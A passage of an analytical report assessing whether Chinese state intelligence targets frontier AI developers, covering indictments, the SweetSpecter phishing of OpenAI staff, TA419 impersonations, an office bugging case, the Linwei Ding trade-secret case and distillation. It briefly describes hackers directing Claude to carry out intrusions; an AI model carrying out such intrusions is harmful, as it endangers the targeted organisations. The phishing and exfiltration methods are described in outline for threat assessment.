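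The laboratory is one of more than 30 organisations in that part of the indictment. Another is a voice technology company in California, which may have worked on speech recognition, a branch of AI, or on telephone systems. Prosecutors listed it under telecommunications. Even if both were AI organisations, they would be a small part of a list that also includes law firms, hospitals, manufacturers and banks' advisers.

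### The robotics programme in Pennsylvania

The Hainan case is much better documented. The US Department of Justice (2021) alleges that on 29 December 2014, the bureau's hackers sent malicious emails to four employees associated with the university's robotics engineering programme. Ten days later, they installed a tool for moving from one computer to another inside the university's network. Prosecutors say the hackers installed it to steal trade secrets about autonomous vehicles.

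The hackers returned and read the university's internal emails from 9 December 2015 to 18 January 2016 through a web shell, a script planted on a server that lets an outsider control it. In August 2016, they installed another piece of malware. The intrusions spanned almost 20 months, so the hackers probably chose the university deliberately.

It is less clear that the hackers got the technology they wanted. Prosecutors allege in general terms that the bureau's front company stole sensitive technology used in "submersibles and autonomous vehicles", but they do not say that any of it came from this university. They give dates for thefts from other victims, such as acoustics research from a Californian university on 21 June 2017 and submarine data from a Virginia contractor on 20 November 2017, but list no such theft in Pennsylvania.

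The hackers are charged with conspiring to steal the university's trade secrets. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement to commit the crime and a step towards it, so prosecutors can prove it even if the theft failed. The indictment is therefore good evidence that the hackers tried to steal autonomous-vehicle technology from the university, but weaker evidence that they succeeded.

Autonomous vehicles depend on AI to recognise what is around them and decide where to go. But this programme also worked on maritime craft, and the Hainan bureau's other university targets mostly did naval or medical research. An internet address also links the intrusion to a maritime campaign. The hackers used it both to read the university's emails and to register an email account, from which they sent malware to defence contractors and maritime research companies in four countries.

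The most likely explanation is that the bureau wanted autonomous vehicles, perhaps for use at sea, and was interested in AI as part of them. The last act that prosecutors list at the university took place more than six years before ChatGPT's release. This targeting does not show that the bureau would want a general-purpose language model.

Similar caution applies to the Guangdong hackers' thefts of source code and algorithms. An algorithm is any procedure for a computer to follow, and the ones they stole were for fluid simulation and medical devices. The thefts show an interest in valuable software, but not necessarily in AI.

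### The Nvidia affair

The most recent allegation against the MSS concerns a personal relationship. According to Tatlow's *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang*, US intelligence officials have concluded that Alice Huang, who once ran the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, was an MSS asset, meaning someone an intelligence service uses to get information or influence. *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) adds that US officials say she was romantically involved with Jensen Huang (no relation), the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models.

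Suspected Chinese hackers have targeted AI organisations, but the best-known public cases have not been tied to a specific MSS bureau. In May 2024, Proofpoint reported a phishing campaign against people working on AI in US companies, universities and government. That October, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had tried unsuccessfully to phish its employees. Neither report attributed the activity to an MSS bureau.

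The officials' reported conclusion is about the ministry as a whole. Joske estimates that provincial agencies carry out most of the MSS's foreign intelligence operations, so a bureau may well have been involved, but that estimate isn't enough to identify one.

It is also unclear what the MSS would have gained. Tatlow emphasises access, noting that Jensen Huang often meets President Trump to discuss semiconductors and that the US government has relaxed its limits on chip exports to China over the past year. Tatlow writes that the MSS seems to have achieved "a massive intelligence coup", but the timing of the export changes does not show that Alice Huang influenced the policy or passed on any information. Nvidia also had an obvious commercial reason to oppose limits on its sales.

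If the officials are right, this is the best evidence so far that the MSS has taken an interest in the AI industry since the boom began. But it concerns a chip company, and the information Tatlow thinks was accessible is about business and export policy. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be information about its chip orders and its conversations with government officials.

### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI

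The clearest attempt to hack a frontier AI developer has a much weaker attribution. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a group that sent malicious emails to the work and personal addresses of some of the company's employees. OpenAI learned of the emails from an outside security team in May 2024.

The senders pretended to be a ChatGPT user who needed help. They attached a compressed file called "some problems.zip", which contained a shortcut. If an employee had opened the shortcut, it would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an outsider run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

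OpenAI describes the whole campaign as a failed attempt and says its security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' inboxes. In its more detailed account, OpenAI says only that it contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that its controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. It does not say what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally cover.

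The company calls SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on an unnamed source's assessment. It does not tie the group to the MSS or any other part of the Chinese government, so the incident is only "China-linked".

The group's aim is uncertain too. Control of an employee's computer could have been a first step towards research secrets or model weights, but it could also have exposed customer data or company emails. According to earlier reports, the group mainly targeted political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company as a target. Given that history, the group might have wanted information about ChatGPT's users or OpenAI's dealings with governments as much as OpenAI's technology.

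### TA419's interest in AI policy

A later campaign used an AI developer's name to reach people outside the company. The security company Proofpoint found that in February 2026, a hacking group it calls TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The hackers asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

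From July, the group impersonated two former government officials. Lynne Parker had held a senior technology post at the White House, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, an economist, had worked at the State Department. The group invited experts to join a fictitious panel on AI policy or help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick the recipients into giving up their passwords. The targets included Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

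The hackers targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. That conclusion is reasonable, since a policy analyst's inbox is more likely to contain draft rules than model weights.

Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which matched what Chinese spies usually look for. If investigators attribute a campaign to China partly because it targeted AI policy experts, the campaign is not fully independent evidence that China is interested in AI policy. The malware and servers are more useful here because they do not depend on assumptions about motive.

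Even a firm link to China would not show that the MSS was behind the campaign. The Hubei bureau's hackers have also impersonated real people, usually journalists, to reach American officials, but many groups use the same trick, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who employed TA419.

The risk to a developer is in what its employees send to people outside the company. An AI company may discuss its views on export controls or military contracts with the kind of expert TA419 approached. Hackers who got into that expert's account could read the company's messages without breaking into the company's network.

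### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025.

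According to the complaint, OpenAI determined that the device had been in place for about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. A recorder there could therefore have captured research secrets and strategy, but not the model weights. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was not authorised to attend meetings in the room and that security cameras showed him near it on several earlier dates.

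ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom. They also alleged that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the United States after his arrest.

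These contacts are suspicious, but they do not establish that Saudi Arabia ordered the recording. Trying to recruit an engineer for a job is different from instructing him to spy. He is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. When they announced the charge, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology and of foreign threats, which suggests a broader case than prosecutors have charged so far.

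The espionage theory had weakened by late November. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer argued prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. On 24 November, a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

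Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin in January, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). The allegations don't involve China, so the case adds no evidence about the MSS, but it shows that an employee can put sensitive conversations at risk without hacking anything.

### Other suspected spying at technology companies

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) groups the OpenAI and Nvidia cases with that of a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis and AI software to governments. Only the Nvidia case has a reported link to the MSS. The suspects have different nationalities and the alleged acts have little in common, which suggests the cases are not part of a single wave of state spying on the AI industry.

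Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It warned that state-backed actors or competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic faces deceptive applicants, but it provides no evidence that a bureau sent them, because a false identity could hide a government spy, a rival's informant or someone who just wants the salary.

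### Has a Chinese state actor stolen model weights?

None of these incidents involved a reported theft of model weights by a Chinese state actor. In the listening-device case, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement covers only one employee, who is not accused of working for China, and does not rule out theft by others.

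Theft of research secrets and distillation are both easy to mistake for theft of model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure, which are research secrets rather than weights. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it doesn't require access to the weights.

The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that no theft has happened. A developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, particularly if the thief disguised the transfer. The Hainan hackers, for example, sent stolen files to Dropbox accounts so that the traffic would look like ordinary Dropbox use. A developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Developers can more easily publicise a failed attack, as OpenAI did with SweetSpecter's.

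However, investigators do find and report small campaigns. Proofpoint noticed TA419 even though it approached fewer than ten people. Repeated attempts on several developers would give defenders more chances to detect one, so a continued lack of reports would gradually become better evidence that bureaus had not succeeded.

Allegations of hacking may take years to become public. The Hainan hackers sent their first emails to the robotics programme in December 2014, and prosecutors made the allegation public in July 2021. With a similar delay, a theft of model weights in mid-2024 would become public around the end of 2030.

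## Does frontier AI fit what the MSS collects?

Prosecutors seldom explain why a bureau chose a victim, but some of the acts they allege suggest which features make a technology attractive to a bureau. Frontier AI has most of these features, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many other industries have them too.

### How the bureaus chose their targets

The Hainan officer Ding Xiaoyang was in contact for a long time with submarine designers at a state-owned shipbuilder. He probably learned from them what they lacked, although prosecutors do not describe what they discussed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ding Xiaoyang* (2021) also alleges that the bureau's hackers stole for state-owned railway and shipbuilding companies and for both state-sponsored and private drug companies.

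Publicity may have drawn the same bureau to its Ebola target. In July 2010, Ding's colleague Zhu Yunmin was already keeping documents about the leadership and funding of the American disease control agency, some of them in Chinese translation. On 11 September 2012, the hackers prepared malware for a research programme that "had begun publicly highlighting" its work on an Ebola treatment and vaccine, and they installed malware there on 1 November. The officers were apparently interested in the subject before they found the laboratory.

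The Hainan hackers also prepared to steal chemical formulas from a Swiss company. On 30 and 31 August 2016, they looked for information about the company and about the keys that let a program upload files to Dropbox. They copied the formulas from 31 August until mid-November.

Hubei's hackers worked partly from a list with 12 American organisations on it, which shows that they had picked particular victims, not just industries. Outsiders don't have the names, so they cannot tell what the 12 had in common.

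At other times, the Hubei group reacted to the news. In March 2018, the day after the American steel tariff, the hackers imitated a steel company's web address, and about a week later that of an international steel trade forum. The US Department of Justice says these addresses helped them "access and surveil" the steel company, and does not mention steelmaking technology. That summer, the group also broke into a manufacturers' lobby group, where it targeted three executives and a board member. In July 2020, after the US Secretary of State called China's claims in the South China Sea unlawful, the group sent malware to the Naval Academy, a maritime studies institute and a think tank. In these cases, the hackers probably wanted to know what Americans would do next.

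### Four tests for a technology

The thefts of technology suggest four questions:

- Do China's national plans name the field?
- Do foreigners lead in it?
- Does someone in China want the technology and have the means to use it?
- Can hackers copy it as files?

Ding's contacts with the shipbuilder make the question about a Chinese recipient the best supported. The chemical formulas show why copying matters. Chinese drug companies could use the Ebola programme's research in their own work, which suggests that bureaus look for foreign expertise.

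The evidence is weakest for the question about national plans. None of these acts involves an officer consulting a plan. The link is inferred from Beijing's promotion of the targeted industries (ships, railways and medicines), for example in Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial policy.

The table applies the questions to three technologies that hackers have sought and to three things that an AI developer holds.

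| | In national plans? | Do foreigners lead? | Is there a Chinese recipient? | Can hackers copy it? | Public record of bureau hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbofan engines | Yes | Yes | Yes, a state-owned company | The designs, but not the skill to build them | Strong |
| Vaccines | Yes | For Ebola, yes; for COVID-19, less clearly | Yes, drug companies | The research, but not the production skill | Strong for attempts, weaker for thefts |
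| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, chip makers | The designs and part of the process | Almost none |
| Model weights | AI in general | Yes, but China is close | Plausible, but none known | Yes, the whole product | None |
| Research secrets | AI in general | Yes, but China is close | Plausible, but none known | Mostly | None at a frontier developer |
| AI policy intelligence | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes, the government | Yes | Strong for other policy, none for AI |

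### Engines, vaccines and chips

Turbofan engines do well on three of the four questions. USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a review by a commission that advises the US Congress, found that China missed its goals in markets dominated by a few global companies, and airliner engines are such a market. The stolen designs also had a clear use. *Socio-Technical Root Cause Analysis of Cyber-enabled Theft of the U.S. Intellectual Property* (2021) lists a hacking campaign from 2010 to 2015 that supported the development of the C919, a Chinese airliner.

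An engine is hard to copy from stolen drawings because making it also requires special materials and years of manufacturing experience. The Jiangsu bureau went after engine technology anyway, so a bureau does not need to be able to steal everything required to make a product before it targets the technology.

Vaccines show that the MSS may also target a field where foreign countries aren't ahead. Chinese companies were among the first to produce COVID-19 vaccines, yet prosecutors allege that the Shanghai bureau had virologists' mailboxes hacked in 2020. A country may want its rivals' results even when it is doing well. The USCC review lists biopharmaceuticals among the industries where China has had more success, so if the bureaus wanted only what China lacked, their interest in medicine should now be falling.

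Chips are the hardest case for the four questions, because they do at least as well as engines on every one but barely appear in the bureau cases. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) found that semiconductors were the most frequent target in 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American firms. Those cases include theft by employees as well as hacking, and most have no known link to an MSS bureau. Insiders, or hackers whom nobody has tied to a bureau, may therefore be responsible for much of the theft of chip technology.

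The four questions can thus help identify what someone in China would want, but they are a poor guide to who will try to take it, or how. Linwei Ding, who took confidential AI files from Google, was an engineer at the company, and a developer that guarded only against a bureau's hackers would have missed him.

### AI in China's national plans

AI appears in China's plans. In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set goals for China to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

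The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) gives AI more attention. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is also the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions give Beijing another reason to want foreign AI technology that it cannot buy.

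But a mention in the plan is weak evidence that a field is a priority. EUCLERA's English translation, *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has more than 60 chapters, on subjects as varied as Hong Kong's prosperity and the rule of law. The promise of extraordinary measures is better evidence because it covers fewer fields. Still, it promises support for Chinese industry, which the government can provide through funding, training and purchasing, without spying.

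If bureaus follow documents like the 2017 plan, their hacking of AI organisations should have increased after the plan came out. The public cases show no such increase, though they allow only a rough check. The known intrusions at the Pennsylvania robotics programme came before the plan, and the break-in at the Virginia laboratory is undated. Long delays before cases become public may hide a rise, but the Hubei and i-Soon cases both cover acts as late as 2023.

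### Model weights

Model weights are easier to turn into a working product than anything else in the table. A thief needs only enough chips to run them, whereas someone who steals engine drawings still has to build the engine.

American companies still lead in frontier AI, but people disagree about how secure the lead is. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, the head of an AI security company, as saying that China lacks the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system said to rival the best American ones, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The smaller the gap, the less a Chinese company would gain from stealing any particular model.

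Chinese developers want access to American models. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) describes a grey market of "relay services", intermediaries through which they reach Claude and GPT models, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially offer in mainland China. But these developers are paying for a model's answers, which they can get without its weights. The MSS seems wary of the trade, and in June 2026 it warned the public that relay services could leak data.

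It is harder to identify who would want the weights themselves. A Chinese company that sold a stolen model would risk exposure, and the US Treasury Secretary has already suggested sanctions on developers that steal intellectual property. An intelligence service could use a stolen model in secret, for example to look for flaws in foreign software, so the MSS might want the weights for its own use. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows an officer or a Chinese laboratory asking for weights, or any contact comparable to Ding's five years with the shipbuilder.

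Beijing seems to think AI models are worth stealing, since it worries about losing its own. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials were considering treating such theft as a national security matter and had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access. This concern does not necessarily mean that Beijing will send its own spies to steal foreign models.

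### Research secrets

Unpublished AI research is much closer to what bureaus have stolen in the past. Hackers linked to bureaus have taken unpublished acoustics research, source code, chemical formulas and product designs. The Hainan group also looked for virus research data that a university in Washington state had licensed exclusively to one company. A competent competitor could use all of this information in its own projects, and the same is true of an AI developer's training methods and experimental results.

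Chinese AI companies already train advanced models, so their engineers could understand a stolen method and try it out. They could use it without revealing its source, because a product seldom shows which experiments its makers skipped. This makes them more natural recipients of research secrets than of weights. But again, no request for such secrets is known. The case would be far stronger if an officer were found to have kept up contacts with an AI laboratory, as Ding did with the submarine designers.

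### AI policy intelligence

The four questions were drawn from thefts of technology and do not suit policy intelligence. Asking whether foreigners lead in their own government's plans makes no sense. But policy intelligence has an obvious recipient and a clear precedent. According to the Hubei indictment, the MSS's areas of focus included secretly identifying and influencing other countries' foreign policy. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) puts political information first among the ministry's targets, along with economic and personal data.

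The Hubei group hacked a steel company and a lobbying group over the steel tariff, which suggests that such spying is likely during trade disputes. There are now similar disputes over AI. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Talks on AI were then expected before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September. An MSS bureau would have a similar reason to read the email of an AI developer whose products were the subject of negotiations.

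Recent campaigns fit this pattern, although nobody has publicly tied them to a bureau. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), Chinese state-backed hackers sent malware to trade groups, law firms and government agencies before trade talks in 2025, pretending to be John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China. TA419, the group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, approached people who work on export controls.

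Of the three, policy intelligence therefore has the best support as something a bureau would collect from an AI developer. Research secrets come next, because they resemble what has been stolen in the past. The case for weights rests mainly on how useful they would be and how completely a thief could copy them.

### The ministry's interest as a security service

The MSS also has reasons to care about AI apart from what Chinese industry wants. An essay in China Leadership Monitor traces the ministry to a merger between the police's counterintelligence department and the Communist Party's investigation department, prompted partly by fears of foreign infiltration. A service responsible for counterintelligence will study any foreign technology that could help spies or hackers get into Chinese systems.

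In the journal of China's internet regulator on 13 September 2026, MSS head Chen Yixin named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much faster to find software flaws and develop malware, and easier to weaponise both (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). He said this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He called the change a "disruptive upgrade" but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

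Hacking was only one of six risks in the article. Chen began with political security and warned that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread rumours cheaply. He then covered espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military uses of AI. He did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

The article was partly routine. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen had written in the same journal in September 2025, accusing some countries of suppressing China's cyber industry. An earlier article by Chen, covered in Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, already warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare". In April 2026, he listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out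 threat landscape* (2026). The September article shows that the ministry's leadership is paying attention to two particular American models, but it does not reveal any order to steal them.

A security service that fears a model might respond by fixing the flaws the model could find, trying to learn what the model can do, spying on the government that might use it, or looking for a way to use it too. The model's weights would help with some of this, but most of it does not require them.

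Most of what is known about Chinese interest in these models concerns access. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become a weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use of it. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Washington restricted the model partly because of concern that a China-linked group had gained access to it. In an earlier campaign, hackers built an attack framework and had Claude do the hacking, which did not require a copy of the model. Commentators at Lawfare thought the campaign looked like an experiment in how AI could support the MSS.

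Denying access could still make theft more attractive. Akoto (2025) argues in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* that American attempts to cut trade ties with China may encourage state-sponsored hacking. If so, restricting legal access to the most capable models would give a bureau more reason to try to steal them. How strong that reason is depends on whether China has cheaper ways to get the same capability.

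### How much does a good fit prove?

The bureaus' known victims come from so many industries that almost any company could find a precedent for being targeted. The security company CrowdStrike, in figures quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that China-linked groups targeted "nearly all 39 global industry sectors" in 2022, though many of those groups have no known link to the MSS.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the bureaus have hacked someone in 95 percent of the industries they care about most and in 90 percent of the others. Learning that they have hacked a given industry then multiplies the odds that it is a priority by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. To show that AI is a priority, we would need evidence that the bureaus target it more often or more persistently than other industries of similar size, and the public cases are too few for that.

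People who believe that China's plans predict its hacking often fail to compare sectors in the plans with sectors outside them. In CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike called one plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target". A CrowdStrike infographic on the next plan, the 13th, showed 10 Chinese groups known to target one of its sectors and 28 known to target another. It covered only sectors in the plan, so readers can't tell whether those numbers are high.

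The Strategist's *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026) argues that hacking followed China's earlier five-year plans in aerospace, healthcare, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors. Its most specific example is 5G, which the 13th five-year plan promoted before Chinese state-aligned groups spied on telecommunications companies around the world. The order of events suggests a link, but telecommunications companies also hold call records, which spies would want regardless of the plan. The article also does not compare these sectors with any that the plans left out.

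Circular reasoning is also a risk. In 2013, the security company Mandiant reported that the group APT1 had targeted at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's 12th Five-Year Plan. Mandiant used this match as part of its case that APT1 was a unit of the Chinese army. As with TA419, the choice of victims helped to attribute the hacking, so it is not independent evidence of what China wants.

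Some of the match may also come from what American companies choose to research. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) observes that private American research often focuses on fields that China is trying to develop under Made in China 2025. If so, even a thief who chose American research laboratories at random would often steal work in a field the plan covers.

Two academic studies make real comparisons, though neither uses five-year plans. *Who spies on whom?* (Akoto 2024) compares pairs of countries and finds that economic espionage tends to be common between those with similar products and manufacturing. This contradicts the traditional view that countries with different products should spy on each other most, because each has something the other lacks. One possible reason for the finding is that a country needs an industry of its own to use stolen secrets. This suggests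 that China's progress in AI will not necessarily make its spies lose interest, and may give them more customers for what they steal. But a finding about pairs of countries cannot show which industry a spy would choose.

Kao and Tadepalli collected their 164 cases from court filings, government announcements, news reports and security companies' publications, and attributed 129 of them to China. Of the targeted industries, 88 percent were "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, compared with 47 percent of all industries. A dual-use industry was therefore about eight times as likely as any other to appear among the targets.

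That is a large difference, and AI has obvious military uses. However, the comparison covers spies from every country, includes employees as well as hackers, and leaves out thefts in which only customer data was taken. Kao and Tadepalli also warn that they could study only detected and reported cases. American investigators may look harder for thefts of military technology, which would exaggerate the difference.

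Their other result is more useful for a frontier AI developer. In more than half the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its industry. The pattern mostly disappeared when they grouped companies into broader industries, which suggests that thieves look for the leader in a narrow field. The few companies that train the most capable models lead such a field, and a bureau that wanted frontier AI research would have only a handful of places to look.

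## Would stolen weights or research be worth more than the alternatives?

A bureau has good reason to hack a frontier AI developer only if it would gain something that China cannot get more easily another way. Chinese companies can query American models, hire people who helped build them, read published research and build on one another's models. These routes already supply much of what a stolen model would, at less risk. They work badly for unreleased models and their training methods.

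### Distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

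The advisory's executive summary accuses companies and does not mention the MSS. It links them to the state only by saying they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and a government can know about something without ordering it. The advisory is therefore evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but not that an MSS bureau has helped them get those capabilities.

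To distil a rival's model, a company writes many questions about the skills it wants its own model to learn, such as programming, and sends them to the rival's model through ordinary accounts or an intermediary. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. It can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's work, and the grades then serve as a reward in further training. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

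The company gets a model that performs more like the original on the skills its questions covered. It does not get the original's weights, because many different sets of weights could produce the same answers. It also learns little from the answers about how the developer trained the model, such as which data the developer chose or which experiments failed. It cannot distil most unreleased models, because it has no way to question them.

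Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged in an April memo that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In the same memo, quoted in Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he called distillation a "fragile" foundation for a company's AI because American developers are getting better at detecting it.

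### How much do Chinese companies depend on it?

There is good evidence that distillation happened. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities. The agencies may have relied partly on these companies' records, so the advisory may not independently confirm the companies' claims.

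The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, a claim that is much harder to support. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. The comparison understates their importance, since developers use distilled answers late in training to teach particular skills, but it shows that most of the model's training data came from elsewhere.

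Some American experts doubt the claim too. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that when Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain away its performance. Ball works for one of the companies whose models the agencies say Moonshot copied, so he had little reason to play the problem down. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation, and that changes in how companies train models are making it less important.

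The dates support Ball. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, so this data could have affected only the last few weeks of training.

Another date in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of the confusion, but GPT-5 still came out after the period the agencies gave.

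China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Distillation is common, but developers usually distil their own models or ones they have permission to use, and the ministry's point does not rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

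Chinese companies probably gained useful skills from American models but built much of their own technology. This lowers the value to a bureau of stealing the weights of any model the public can already use.

### Linwei Ding and the insider route

An employee can take things that questioning would not reveal. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and began stealing from it three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he took thousands of pages of confidential information. The pages covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some included chip blueprints.

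In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the thefts were for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. That description is now out of date. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out all the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government.

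The judge's reasons for acquitting Ding bear on whether the case can be cited as Chinese state espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports his finding that nothing at trial tied the people Ding worked with in China to the state. He wrote that, at most, Ding had developed a desire to make money from the government by late 2023. In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, a company he was forming in China.

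On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions target his business network and do not revive the espionage charges. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that he is appealing his conviction.

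The courts have therefore established that an engineer stole AI research secrets from a leading developer for a private Chinese company, but they have not established a link to the MSS. The case still shows how much one employee can take. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding left with thousands of pages. An intelligence service that recruited someone in a similar job could expect that person to choose more carefully what to take.

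### Hiring and published research

Ding's recruiters could have benefited from his knowledge without any stolen files. An experienced engineer remembers which approaches worked and knows how to fix a training run that is going wrong. Competitors can hire people with this knowledge, as ByteDance did in early 2025 when it recruited Wu Yonghui, a senior AI researcher at Google, to lead research on its models. Such moves are legal as long as the employee takes no trade secrets. But a company has to find someone willing to move, and each person knows only part of what a large laboratory does.

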